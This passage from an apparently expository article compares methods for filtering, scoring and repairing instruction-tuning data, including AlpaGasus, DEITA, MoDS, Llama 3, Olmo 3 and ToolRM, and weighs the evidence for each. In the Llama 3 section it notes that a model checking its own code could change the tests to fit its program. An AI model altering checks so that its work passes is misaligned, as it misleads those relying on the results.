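At 13B the same sum is 1.14 − 2.91 = −1.77. Choosing examples with the filter instead of at random gained 1.14, but discarding four fifths of the data lost 2.91.

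### When the filter and the judge are related

OpenAI made both ChatGPT, which chose the data, and GPT-4, which graded the answers. If both models score the same tone, layout and amount of detail highly, the trained model's grades can rise without its answers becoming more correct. A random-subset control doesn't rule this out, because the random subset has less of the favoured style than the data ChatGPT chose.

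As a partial check, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude 2 as the filter. Training on the 8,000 examples it selected produced a better model than training on 8,000 random ones, and a better model than training on the full data on three of the four test sets. However, GPT-4 was still the judge, and models from different companies can favor similar responses.

The human study is stronger evidence that the filtered model's advantage didn't come only from using GPT-4 as the judge. Three people compared the filtered and full-data 13B models' answers to 160 prompts, and the majority decided each result. The filtered model won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33. If people had no preference, a split as uneven as 63 to 33 would occur less than 1% of the time.

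People in this study preferred the filtered model to the one trained on all the data, but they didn't compare it with the random-subset control. The evidence that the choice of examples mattered, and not just their number, therefore still comes from GPT-4's judgments and the small benchmark margins. The guidelines also included comprehensiveness as a criterion, which may have led people to favour fuller answers, as a model judge would.

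Length bias in the filter is not the explanation, because *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) reports that the thousand longest Alpaca examples barely overlap with the thousand that ChatGPT rated highest, and that most of the longest ones scored only 3.5. Selecting examples by length may even work better than selecting them by rating. On another dataset, Evol-Instruct, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both preferred a model trained on the thousand longest examples to one trained on the thousand highest-rated, though these judges may themselves favour long answers.

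### The missing code

The filter removed coding examples more often than others. Chen and colleagues counted 718 examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#. The filter removed 88.16% of these, leaving 85, compared with 82.25% of the whole dataset. They also compared the 7B models on 29 skills. The filtered model did at least as well as the full-data model on 22 of them and worse on the other seven, including code generation. They attribute the weaker code generation to the missing coding examples.

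I would put less weight on the filter's bias than they do.

Random selection would have kept about 127 of the 718 examples, only 42 more than the filter did, so most of the loss comes from shrinking the dataset. The filtered models also did no worse on HumanEval than the full-data ones. Still, a developer can easily avoid the problem by setting a quota for each type of task.

### DEITA: turning ratings into a small scorer

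AlpaGasus calls ChatGPT for every example, which is expensive for large datasets. ChatGPT also tends to give most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with a method called DEITA.

They began with 2,000 Alpaca examples. For each one, ChatGPT rewrote the response five times, each time making it more helpful, relevant, detailed or creative. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions at once, which brought out differences that it missed when rating examples one at a time. They trained a LLaMA 7B model to predict these scores, so anyone can rate the quality of new data without paying for ChatGPT. They built a second scorer in the same way for the complexity of prompts. They score a conversation by adding up the scores of its turns, which presumably favours long conversations.

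To test the quality scorer, they selected 6,000 examples from each of two pools, one of 300,000 examples from stronger datasets and one of 100,000 from weaker datasets, including Alpaca. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on the selected examples and had GPT-4 grade its answers to MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, from 1 to 10. Because of the cost, they applied AlpaGasus-style rating only to a random 50,000 examples from each pool.

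| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| AlpaGasus-style rating, from 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA quality scorer, from 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA quality scorer, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Here AlpaGasus-style rating did worse than random selection on both pools, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. The DEITA scorer did better, but on the weaker pool taking the longest responses worked nearly as well. Small differences in this table are weak evidence, because the paper reports random selection from the weaker pool as 4.93 here and 4.34 elsewhere.

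The full method combines both scorers and skips examples that are too similar to those already chosen. A model trained on 6,000 examples selected this way matched or beat open models of the time trained on more than ten times as much data. Such selectors did less well in later tests on pools of a million examples or more.

### Repairing examples instead of deleting them

Deleting an example because its response is bad often discards a good prompt. Liu, Tao and colleagues cite the missing code in AlpaGasus as a reason to repair examples instead. But if a prompt asks for a summary of an article that isn't there, repairing the example means inventing the article, and deletion is probably better.

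Their experts spent 129 person-days on the 6,000 examples. Putting the 2,301 revised examples back into Alpaca changed only about 4% of the data but raised the average win rate in the PandaLM comparison from 50.8% to 53.7%. AlpaGasus reached 52.3% in the same comparison.

Revising all 52,002 examples by hand would have cost too much, so they trained a model, CoachLM, to do it. They fine-tuned ChatGLM2, a chat model with 6 billion parameters, to produce the expert's version of an example when prompted with the original. Training on only the 30% of revisions with the most changes worked best. CoachLM then rewrote nearly the whole dataset. The share of examples that ChatGPT rated at 4.5 or above rose from 17.7% to 78.9%, and the win rate of the model trained on the revised dataset rose to 68.5%.

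People saw a smaller improvement. Three reviewers who didn't know which version they were reading rated the original responses 71.2 out of 100 on average and the revised ones 75.0. For answers from the trained models, the averages were 58.6 and 64.3.

Much of the gain could come from longer responses and from the rewriting model's own knowledge and habits, not from repair. The average response grew from 43.9 to 143.1 words, and there was no control with equally long but otherwise unimproved responses. When the team used all the expert revisions but built CoachLM on plain LLaMA instead of ChatGLM2, the model trained on its rewrites had a win rate of 49.3% on one test set, barely above the original Alpaca's 48.0%. With ChatGLM2 the win rate was 56.7%, so the experts' revisions did little unless a stronger model applied them.

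Longer responses were not always better. One reviewer found a case where CoachLM expanded on an invented claim as if it were true, and another thought its answers to simple sums were too detailed.

### Rebuilding low-scoring examples

In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined discarded examples into new ones. They started with about 300,000 examples from Alpaca and four other datasets. GPT-4o mini rated each from 0 to 5 for rarity, complexity and informativeness, and the researchers used a statistical method to correct ratings that were inconsistent with those of similar examples. After removing format-dependent material, such as code and tables, they had 123,786 examples with scores of 0 to 2.

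They grouped these by meaning and picked representatives from each group. For each combination of source examples, GPT-4o mini identified the main ideas and how the topics were related, then wrote new examples using strategies chosen to suit that relationship. It then checked whether each draft covered the key terms and included the necessary context, whether the question was clear, and whether the response answered it. Each type of failure triggered a fixed repair instruction, with at most two further attempts. A second round of checks improved only the response. The process yielded 54,888 new examples.

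The table gives average scores on five benchmarks for two base models. The selection methods all had to choose 54,888 examples from the low-scoring pool.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| All low-scoring examples | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random low-scoring examples | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Best selection method for each model | 49.7 | 57.0 |
| Each example rewritten on its own | 46.1 | 52.7 |
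| Rebuilt examples | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| All high-scoring examples | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Full dataset | 48.7 | 56.8 |

The rebuilt examples clearly beat random ones from the same pool. The gain can't come entirely from having a stronger model write the data, because data that GPT-4o mini merged directly, without the checks and repairs, scored only 45.6 and 51.9. Rewriting examples one at a time, which is closer to what CoachLM does, did worse than using random examples unrepaired. AlpaGasus-style rating and DEITA each beat random selection with one base model and lost to it with the other.

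These results are weaker evidence for repair over deletion than they look, though. A developer who deletes bad data trains on the high-scoring examples, not on a selection from the rejects, so the high-scoring set is the relevant comparison. The rebuilt data beat that set by 1.9 and 1.4 points, but the lead depends largely on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Without TruthfulQA, the high-scoring set was slightly ahead for Mistral (53.1 against 52.9) and slightly behind for Llama (59.5 against 59.9). For Llama, the full dataset beat both, with 60.8. The main comparisons also don't test adding the repaired data to the good examples, which is its most obvious use.

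Yang and colleagues checked 30 of the rebuilt examples by hand, and only 14 met all five of their criteria. In 12 of the 30, the answer was unfaithful to its sources or inconsistent. Because the sample is small, the true share of fully acceptable examples could be from about 30% to 64%. Even at 64%, about a third of the data would have faults that the automatic checks missed. Because the method sets aside code and tables before it starts, it could not have recovered many of the programming examples that AlpaGasus lost.

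## MoDS and Llama 3: reward scores as a filter for general instruction data

In most of the Alpaca experiments, ChatGPT rated the examples, either directly or through a small model trained to imitate it. A reward model trained on human preferences is an obvious alternative, since it can take little compute to run and gives the same example the same score each time. But a filter applies one cut-off to all prompts, so it can remove the wrong examples if scores aren't comparable across prompts.

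### How MoDS chooses examples

*MoDS* (Du, Zong and Zhang, 2023) selects a small training set suited to one particular model, LLaMA 2 7B. The examples should be high-quality, cover many kinds of request, and teach the model something it can't already do. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project is used for both the first and last criteria. It is based on DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than LLaMA 2, and was trained on four collections of human feedback.

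In the first step, the reward model scores every example, and the researchers keep those that score above a threshold, α, which was 0 for Alpaca. A one-sentence definition of economics scores 6.44. The answer "11" to 2^3 + 3^2 scores −3.09, so the filter removes it (the correct answer is 17). The filter also removes a response that claims to have assigned a task to the design team, which scores −0.006.

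No rule about length or format would have caught the wrong sum. But we can't tell from one score whether the answer scored low because it was wrong or because it was a bare number with no working. The correct answer, "17", might have scored badly too, and scoring both would have been an easy way to check.

The second step picks a varied seed set from the examples that passed. An older language model, BERT, turns each instruction into a vector, and an algorithm called k-center greedy then adds one example at a time:

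next example = the i that maximises min d(i, j), where j runs over the examples already chosen.

At each step, the algorithm measures the distance from each remaining example to the nearest chosen one, then takes the example with the largest distance. Suppose five examples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the algorithm has already chosen 0. It takes 10 next, the farthest from 0. Then it takes 2, which is two units from its nearest chosen example, while 1 and 9 are only one unit from theirs. Random selection would draw mainly from the most common kinds of request.

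In the third step, Du and colleagues fine-tune LLaMA 2 on the seed set and have the resulting model answer every prompt that passed the first filter. The reward model scores these answers. If an answer scores below a second threshold, β, they treat the prompt as one the model still needs to learn. They use k-center greedy again to pick a varied subset of these prompts, add the subset with its original answers to the seed set, and fine-tune a fresh copy of LLaMA 2 on the combined data.

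For Alpaca, both thresholds were 0. For a larger mixture of datasets, α was 1 and β was −1, so every prompt chosen from the mixture in the third step has an original response that scores above 1 and a model response that scores below −1. These scores differ by more than two points, so under the Bradley–Terry formula people would prefer the original response at least 88% of the time. With Alpaca's thresholds, scores of 0.1 and −0.1 would be enough, and the formula then gives only 55%.

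### 4,000 examples against 214,526

The mixture combined Alpaca with five other datasets and had 214,526 examples. Du and colleagues selected 1,000 seed examples and 3,000 more, less than 2% of the total. They trained one model on the selection and another on the full mixture, each for three passes through its data. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 1,030 prompts from five test sets, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The model trained on the 4,000 selected examples did clearly better.

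The paper gives exact counts for a similar experiment on Alpaca, in which GPT-4 compared each model with one trained on all 52,002 examples. The table shows the totals across the five test sets.

| Training data selected from Alpaca | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoDS, 1,000 examples | 589 | 255 | 186 |
| MoDS, 2,000 examples | 644 | 235 | 151 |
| Self-guided selection, about 2,600 examples | 618 | 238 | 174 |

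Self-guided selection, an earlier method, ranks examples by how difficult they are for the model itself and uses no reward model. Its selected data did nearly as well as the larger MoDS set and better than the smaller one. So beating the full Alpaca dataset by a large margin doesn't require a reward filter, and the MoDS result on its own is weak evidence that a reward filter helps.

Du and colleagues also tested parts of their method on the mixture. Choosing 1,000 examples from the filtered pool with k-center greedy produced a much better model than choosing them at random. Replacing the 3,000 additional examples with more seed examples, while keeping the total at 4,000, made the model worse. Adding more examples in the third step helped up to about 3,000, after which the gains levelled off.

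All of these tests start from the pool that has already passed the reward threshold, so they give evidence for the second and third steps but don't isolate the effect of the reward filter. That would take a run without the threshold, or a comparison between models trained on random examples from the filtered pool and from all 214,526 examples. The researchers had already trained a model on 1,000 random examples from the filtered pool, so the comparison needed only one more model, trained on 1,000 random examples from the unfiltered mixture.

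The filter may also matter more in this method than it would elsewhere, because k-center greedy selects unusual examples, and some of the most unusual prompts in an uncleaned dataset are probably garbled or cut short. A threshold may help mainly by removing those prompts before selection, in which case it would be less useful to a developer who samples at random.

### Llama 3: keeping what either scorer likes

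Meta used reward scores at a much larger scale, as one part of a longer procedure. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), most of the fine-tuning data for the Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters, was generated by models. Meta trained a reward model on human comparisons, leaving out pairs in which the annotator saw little difference. For each prompt from the annotators, the latest version of Llama 3 then generated 10 to 30 responses, and the one the reward model scored highest was kept. Training took six rounds, each with new data.

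After this best-of-n selection, the developers filtered the whole dataset, starting with rules about tone. Early data had too many emojis and exclamation points, and too many responses that began with an apology. The developers adjusted the share of examples containing phrases like "I'm sorry" rather than banning them, which is sensible because a model sometimes has good reason to apologise.

Next, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned as a classifier sorted the data by topic, first into broad groups such as mathematical reasoning and then into narrower ones such as geometry.

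The developers kept an example if either the reward model or Llama 3 itself rated it as high quality. For the reward model, this meant a score in the top quarter. For Llama 3, it meant the maximum rating. They prompted Llama 3 to rate general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and coding examples on a two-point scale for bugs and the user's intention.

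The two scorers had "high disagreement rates", but the report gives no figure. It justifies the either-or rule by saying that combining the scores gave the best recall on an internal test set. Recall here presumably means the share of good examples the filter keeps, not the share of defective ones it removes. By that measure, the rule can't do worse than one scorer alone, because it keeps everything that either scorer would keep.

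The drawback is lower precision, as an invented example shows. Suppose 400 of 1,000 examples are good. Each scorer marks 250 as high quality, of which 170 are good. The two agree on only 90 of these, of which 80 are good.

| Rule | Examples kept | Good examples kept | Share of kept examples that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 250 | 170 | 68% |
| Either scorer | 410 | 260 | 63% |
| Both scorers | 90 | 80 | 89% |

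The either-or rule keeps far more of the good examples, but it also keeps 150 bad ones, nearly twice the 80 that a single scorer keeps. Which rule leads to a better model depends on how harmful the bad examples are and how much data the developer can do without.

Where best-of-n selection had already chosen the response, the reward model was scoring responses it had already ranked highest. Differences between those scores probably reflect the prompts as much as the responses, so the top quarter may contain many prompts that tend to get high scores.

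The developers also scored difficulty in two ways. They had Llama 3 70B list the separate intentions in each prompt, assuming that prompts with more intentions are more complex, and they had Llama 3 rate the difficulty of each dialogue on a three-point scale.

To remove near-duplicates, the developers grouped whole dialogues by meaning and sorted each group by quality score times difficulty score. They then went down each list, keeping a dialogue only if it wasn't too similar to those already seen in its group. With scores from 1 to 3, for instance, a difficult dialogue of middling quality (3 × 2 = 6) would come before an easy one of top quality (1 × 3 = 3). If the two were near-copies, they would keep only the difficult one.

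### A code filter that made the model worse

The Llama 3 report includes no training comparison for this general procedure, so it doesn't show which steps helped. It does describe the effect of a stricter filter for code. Earlier versions of Llama 3 could give each coding example one point for correctness and one for style, and the developers kept only examples that received both. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter disproportionately removed examples with hard prompts.

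This is a likely problem for any filter that demands a faultless response. Responses to hard prompts are more likely to contain mistakes, so filtering out mistakes also tends to remove hard prompts. The developers revised responses to some of the hardest prompts until the judge accepted them, much as CoachLM repaired Alpaca examples instead of deleting them. According to the report, which includes no numbers on this, the revisions restored the balance between quality and difficulty and gave the best results.

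*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how the developers tested the code in about a million synthetic coding dialogues instead of relying only on the judge's opinion. Software checked each program for syntax and other errors, then ran it against tests that the model had written. If a program failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. A program that passed could still be wrong, because the model could also change the tests to fit its program. The developers introduced this feedback after finding that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked output didn't help and could make it worse.

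### Olmo 3: checking answers without a reward threshold

By late 2025, some developers were relying less on general quality scores. *Olmo 3* lists no reward-score threshold among the filtering steps for its supervised reasoning data. Besides applying surface rules, the pipeline checks responses for correctness wherever a program can do so. For one set of Python problems, QwQ wrote up to 16 solutions per problem, and the developers kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For prompts with precise constraints, such as a word limit, programs checked that the response met each one.

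These checks can remove far more examples than the surface rules do. One dataset of constrained prompts shrank from 286,003 examples to 135,851, although the surface rules removed less than 2%. Failed constraints probably explain most of the loss.

For ordinary chat prompts, which rarely have a single correct answer, the developers used responses from DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model, and applied only rules and a topic filter. The topic filter removed or reduced requests that Olmo couldn't fulfil, such as making an image, and excess simple greetings. The developers judged its effect with what they call a "vibe test", trying the trained model on their own questions. That is weak evidence, though standard benchmarks may not measure the behaviour they wanted to change.

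They tested whole datasets more systematically, training separate models on a base mix of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 more from one candidate source. The average score on nine benchmarks was 39.2 for the base mix and rose with every addition, to as much as 47.3. Scores on individual benchmarks did not always rise. Adding one set of constrained prompts nearly doubled the score on an instruction-following test, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered the score on a coding test from 35.4 to 25.0.

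The additions also made the training set up to twice as large, so these results don't show whether better data or more data caused the change. Two other experiments replaced the base mix's coding examples with a different coding dataset, and the average fell in both. With NVIDIA's coding data it fell to 34.5, and the model did worse on eight of the nine benchmarks, including both coding benchmarks.

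The final mix still includes 113,777 examples from that source, because the developers included at least part of every dataset that helped on any benchmark. This source's only gain was two points on GPQA, a science test on which scores typically varied by about 1.5 points between repeated runs of the same model. With nine benchmarks, a useless dataset could easily improve at least one score by chance.

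To remove test items from the training data, the developers dropped any example that contained at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences, not counting generic phrases and strings of mathematical symbols.

The next training stage showed the limits of scoring examples by quality alone. Olmo got worse when the developers fine-tuned it further on reasoning from the larger Qwen3 32B. It improved when they used the same model's responses as the preferred half of preference pairs, with responses from a tiny Qwen model as the other half. They filtered only the preferred responses, since a bad rejected response may make the contrast more useful. A reward score depends only on the prompt and the response, so it can't show whether a particular model still has anything to learn from a good response, which the third step of MoDS tried to measure.

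The Olmo pipeline still uses model ratings. For web-search data, GPT-5 rated questions on a five-point scale, and the developers kept those rated 4 or 5. Some developers of tool-use data train reward models only for tool use.

### Equal-size tests with different results

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compares a reward filter with random selection in building a model judge with 8 billion parameters. The developers had 16 public datasets of responses and judgments. They used ArmoRM, a ready-made reward model, to filter four of the largest, which they expected to vary most in quality.

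For each dataset, the developers trained one model on examples chosen by the reward model and another on an equal number of random examples, for instance 20,000 of each. They then measured how well these judge models picked the better of two responses and how closely their scores matched the reference scores. The filter was highly effective on some datasets and made less difference on others, so the developers chose a separate threshold for each dataset and used the results to decide which filtered sets to include.

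This is better evidence than MoDS provides, because dataset size can't explain the difference. But it comes from training a judge, and the benefits might not be the same for a chatbot. The effect also depends on the dataset, as one would expect if some sources contain many poor examples and others few, so a threshold that works on one source may be a bad choice for another.

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a related result with CuratorKIT, a software library for preparing training data. They used Qwen3 models of three sizes to generate questions and answers based on contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, and planted faults in about 20% of the examples. Two filters then checked the data. The first compared each answer with its source passage. The second, called the reward gate, used a prompted model judge rather than a trained reward model to rate qualities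 such as helpfulness, without access to the passage.

They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each version of the data and tested it on 1,400 new prompts. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

| Model that wrote the data | No filter | Source check only | Reward gate only | Both filters | Gain from both |
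|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.5227 | 0.5372 | 0.5368 | 0.5388 | 3.1% |
| 4B | 0.5577 | 0.5535 | 0.5599 | 0.5606 | 0.5% |
| 8B | 0.5734 | 0.5761 | 0.5667 | 0.5764 | 0.5% |

The CuratorKIT paper doesn't report how many examples each model trained on, but a companion paper by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, does. Each version used about 3,000 examples, except the one with only the source check, which used 5,000. The main comparison, between no filter and both filters, therefore used training sets of roughly equal size. If the researchers drew the 3,000 unfiltered examples at random from the 8,000 or so available, that version amounts to a random-subset control, though they don't describe it as one.

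The gain with the smallest generator is probably real, since all the filtered versions beat the unfiltered one by similar amounts. The gains with the larger generators are about 0.003 on the ROUGE-L scale, and the researchers say that differences this small could be noise. With data from the 8B model, the reward gate alone scored lower than no filtering. Using a better generator helped much more than filtering did: without filtering, switching from the 1.7B to the 8B model raised the score by 9.7%.

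The share of planted faults that the filters caught was a poor guide to how much they improved training. With the 1.7B generator, they caught only 17% to 37% of the planted faults, depending on the type of fault and the judge model. With the 8B generator, they caught 77% to 90% of three types and 28% to 42% of the fourth, poor instructions. Yet the training gain was about six times as large with the 1.7B generator. The small model presumably made many mistakes of its own, and removing those may have mattered more than removing the planted ones.

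The companion paper also measures how much the two filters overlap, which the Llama 3 report does not. Examples rejected by both filters made up only 23% to 32% of those rejected by either, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the two sets of rejected examples as largely disjoint. But with the larger of the two judge models they tested, the overlap is low mainly because the reward gate rejected about twice as many examples as the source check. With that model, the gate rejected 68% to 77% of the examples that the source check rejected, compared with 32% to 53% with the smaller model.

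Still, a general quality rating can't replace checking a response against its source. On a separate set of 3,507 labeled dialogue responses, the reward gate passed only 14% to 45% of the responses that were faithful to their source, depending on the judge. An accurate response can be too brief or plain to earn a high helpfulness rating.

Finally, the researchers tried to repair rejected examples by regenerating answers at different temperatures (which control randomness), tightening the prompt, or rewriting the answer to address the judge's main criticism. This produced 42% more accepted examples than filtering alone, 19,940 against 14,047 across the three generators. When they trained on similar numbers of examples from the repaired and filtered pools, the repairs did not improve ROUGE-L. With the 8B generator, the score fell to 0.5585, below the score with no filter, even though every repaired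 example had passed the same quality checks as the rest.

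## Tool use and other specialised data: reward models trained for one domain

General quality ratings cover qualities such as helpfulness and tone, but success at a specialised task such as tool use can depend on getting a single number right. In tool use, developers give a model a list of functions, such as a weather lookup or a booking system, with a description of each function's parameters. To use a function, the model writes a tool call that names the function and gives a value for each parameter, and other software then runs the call.

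*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks whether a person who weighs 150 pounds and is 5 feet 10 inches tall will get type 2 diabetes. The prediction function takes weight in pounds and height in inches. The call names the right function and gives the right weight, but it gives the height as 68 inches instead of 70. The software would run this call without an error and return a prediction for someone two inches shorter. A format rule can check that the height is a whole number, but not that it matches the height the user gave.

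### How general scorers do on tool calls

Agarwal and colleagues at IBM built a benchmark, FC-RewardBench, to measure how well scorers spot such errors. It has 1,500 requests, each with a correct call and a wrong one that a language model produced. The most common fault, in 650 cases, is a wrong parameter value, such as 5 players instead of 6. Another 403 calls have the wrong function name, and 245 have the wrong number of functions. Only 124, or 8%, have a fault that a format rule would be sure to catch, such as a missing required parameter or a value of the wrong type.

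The researchers tested eight general reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all of which had scored well on the earlier benchmark by Lambert and colleagues. A model gets a case right if it rates the correct call above the incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. The reward models' results varied, and most did not repeat their earlier success on tool calls. Six large language models used as judges all exceeded 80%. But the judges saw both calls side by side, which makes a single differing value easy to spot, while the reward models scored each call separately. A filter usually sees only one call, so the judges might do worse as filters than they did here.

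### Learning from other models' mistakes

ToolRM is a set of reward models trained only on tool calls. Agarwal and colleagues started with public datasets that contain requests, lists of tools and reference calls. They had 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters write their own calls for the same requests. Because the models might already have seen the datasets, the researchers replaced function and parameter names with random strings, which made it harder to repeat a memorised answer.

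They discarded calls that matched the reference exactly and kept the mismatches as negative examples, at most one per request. This gave 180,000 preference pairs: 85,000 from single-turn requests, 85,000 from longer conversations, and 10,000 from requests that the model lacked the information or tools to fulfil. The method needs no manual labelling, but it treats every mismatch as an error, so some of the negative examples are probably acceptable calls with, for example, a city's name written differently.

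The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) on these pairs. For a correct call a and a wrong call b, the loss is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty plus a second term:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) + 0.01 · (r(x,a) + r(x,b))².

The second term could help when the model serves as a filter. The Bradley–Terry term depends only on the difference between two scores, so it treats 7 and 5 the same as 1 and −1. The second term adds 0.01 × 12² = 1.44 to the loss for the first pair and nothing for the second. Training therefore pulls the midpoint between the scores of the right and wrong calls towards zero for every request. This should make scores easier to compare across requests, though Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

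On FC-RewardBench, the two larger versions of ToolRM beat all the general reward models and judges, but they had an advantage. According to the paper's list of sources, 1,088 of the benchmark's 1,500 wrong calls (73%) came from models that had also supplied ToolRM's negative examples, and nearly half came from the smallest of those models. ToolRM may have learned patterns in those models' output as well as what makes a call wrong.

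Best-of-n selection on other benchmarks gives better evidence. When the largest ToolRM chose among 32 calls from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 64.4%. That is slightly above the 63.8% that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached with one attempt. Accuracy rose much less for stronger generators.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, selection cut total errors on single-turn tasks from 742 to 573, but errors on requests that no valid call could satisfy rose from 185 to 210. Such requests make up only about 6% of ToolRM's training pairs. A filter with this tendency might keep examples of needless calls and discard ones where the model correctly makes no call.

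### Training on the half that ToolRM ranked highest

For the filtering experiment, Agarwal and colleagues collected 16,000 examples from four datasets that ToolRM hadn't trained on. They scored the examples with the largest ToolRM and kept the highest-scoring 8,000. They then fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for one pass over each version of the data, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

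| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | All 16,000 | Random 8,000 | Top 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 49.6 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| ToolAlpaca | 38.0 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| NexusRaven | 64.8 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| API-Bank, level 1 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 49.9 | 63.7 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 66.2 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 66.2 |
| SealTools | 37.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 73.7 |
| Average | 54.0 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Fine-tuning on all the data raised the average by 7 points. Five sixths of that gain came from the SealTools test. SealTools was also one of the four training datasets, so training prepared the model for that test in particular.

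The comparison of the top 8,000 with the full dataset splits as before:

62.5 − 61.0 = (62.5 − 58.4) + (58.4 − 61.0), or 1.5 = 4.1 − 2.6.

Choosing examples with ToolRM instead of at random raised the average score by 4.1 points, and halving the data lowered it by 2.6. On averages alone, the filter was a clear success, and a larger one than AlpaGasus had on its fixed-answer benchmarks.

The individual benchmark results are less convincing, because the whole 4.1-point gain comes from the two API-Bank tests. On the other four benchmarks, the average is 61.3 for the top half, 61.7 for the random half and 61.3 for all the data, so the filter made no difference there. Even on API-Bank, no fine-tuned model beat the original Llama. The filter only prevented most of the harm that fine-tuning on the other versions of the data caused.

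That could still be valuable if it is real. But a random half should contain about the same mix of examples as the whole, and the two models trained on them differ by 7.5 and 9.4 points on API-Bank. Perhaps the model needs the extra training to recover on those tests, or perhaps the scores vary a lot from run to run. We can't tell which, because Agarwal and colleagues report only one random subset, with no repeated runs or error bars. Training on four or five different random halves would have answered the question.

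The experiment also doesn't test filtering with a general reward model, a model judge or format rules, so it doesn't show that a scorer built for tool calls filters training data better than a general one would. The benchmark and the best-of-n results are better evidence for specialised scorers.

### Scorers for multi-document questions and finance

*MDCure* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scorer for questions that require a model to combine information from several documents. Even a clear question with a correct answer is useless for this purpose if one document is enough to answer it. The scorer rates each example from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The three general criteria (relevance, factual coherence and creativity) each have a weight of 1/9. The other three (use of several documents, attention to the relationships between them, and complexity) each have a weight of 2/9. An example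 that gets 5 on the general criteria and 1 on the others scores (3 × 5 + 6 × 1)/9 = 2.33, whereas equal weights would give it 3.

The scorer is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to predict GPT-4o's ratings of about 20,000 examples on the six criteria. DEITA's scorers similarly learn from ChatGPT's ratings. Unlike ToolRM, which learns differences between pairs, a model trained this way learns ratings directly, so its scores for different prompts at least share a scale.

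GPT-3.5 then wrote more than 220,000 questions and answers about groups of related news articles. The researchers fine-tuned six models on three sets of about 72,000 examples each: unfiltered examples, examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highly, and examples that their own scorer had rated highly. The table shows each model's average score over all the test sets.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Unfiltered | GPT-3.5 filter | MDCure scorer |
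|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, 250M | 14.5 | 23.2 | 24.1 | 25.4 |
| FLAN-T5, 750M | 24.0 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 25.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 27.4 | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 24.3 | 31.1 | 32.1 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 37.1 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 38.5 |

The order is the same in all six rows, which is better evidence than ToolRM's single comparison because the same filter is unlikely to come out ahead six times by chance. In another test with two of the models, 12,000 filtered examples did at least as well as 72,000 unfiltered ones in at least ten of twelve comparisons.

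Unfiltered data made the largest model worse, while filtered data made it slightly better. Much of the decline was on two test sets. The score fell from 25.1 to 3.6 on recognising the same event in different documents, and from 88.2 to 70.4 on summarising news.

It is less clear why the MDCure scorer beat GPT-3.5. The prompt for GPT-3.5 also asked whether an example required several documents, so both filters were specialised. GPT-4o may be a better source of ratings. When the researchers weighted all six criteria equally, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on the resulting selection scored 68.9 on news summaries instead of 82.7. But when they dropped any one criterion and weighted the other five equally, the score was always above 80. It's hard to see why equal weights would lower the score so much more with six criteria than with five, so the drop to 68.9 may be partly noise.

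In finance, as in medicine, some labels have to come from experts in the field. Zheng, Du and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agentar-Fin-R1* how Ant Group built a rating model for financial questions and answers. Several language models answered each question, and the developers measured agreement by averaging the similarity of every pair of answers. Three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would have an agreement of 0.7. Financial experts also assessed a sample of the data. The developers trained the rating model on both the agreement scores and the expert assessments. To enter the final dataset, an example had to score above a threshold and pass separate checks.

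Agreement between models is easy to measure, but models that share a misconception will agree on a wrong answer. Models will also disagree more often on hard questions, so a rating model trained on agreement could remove a disproportionate number of them, as the strict code filter for Llama 3 did.

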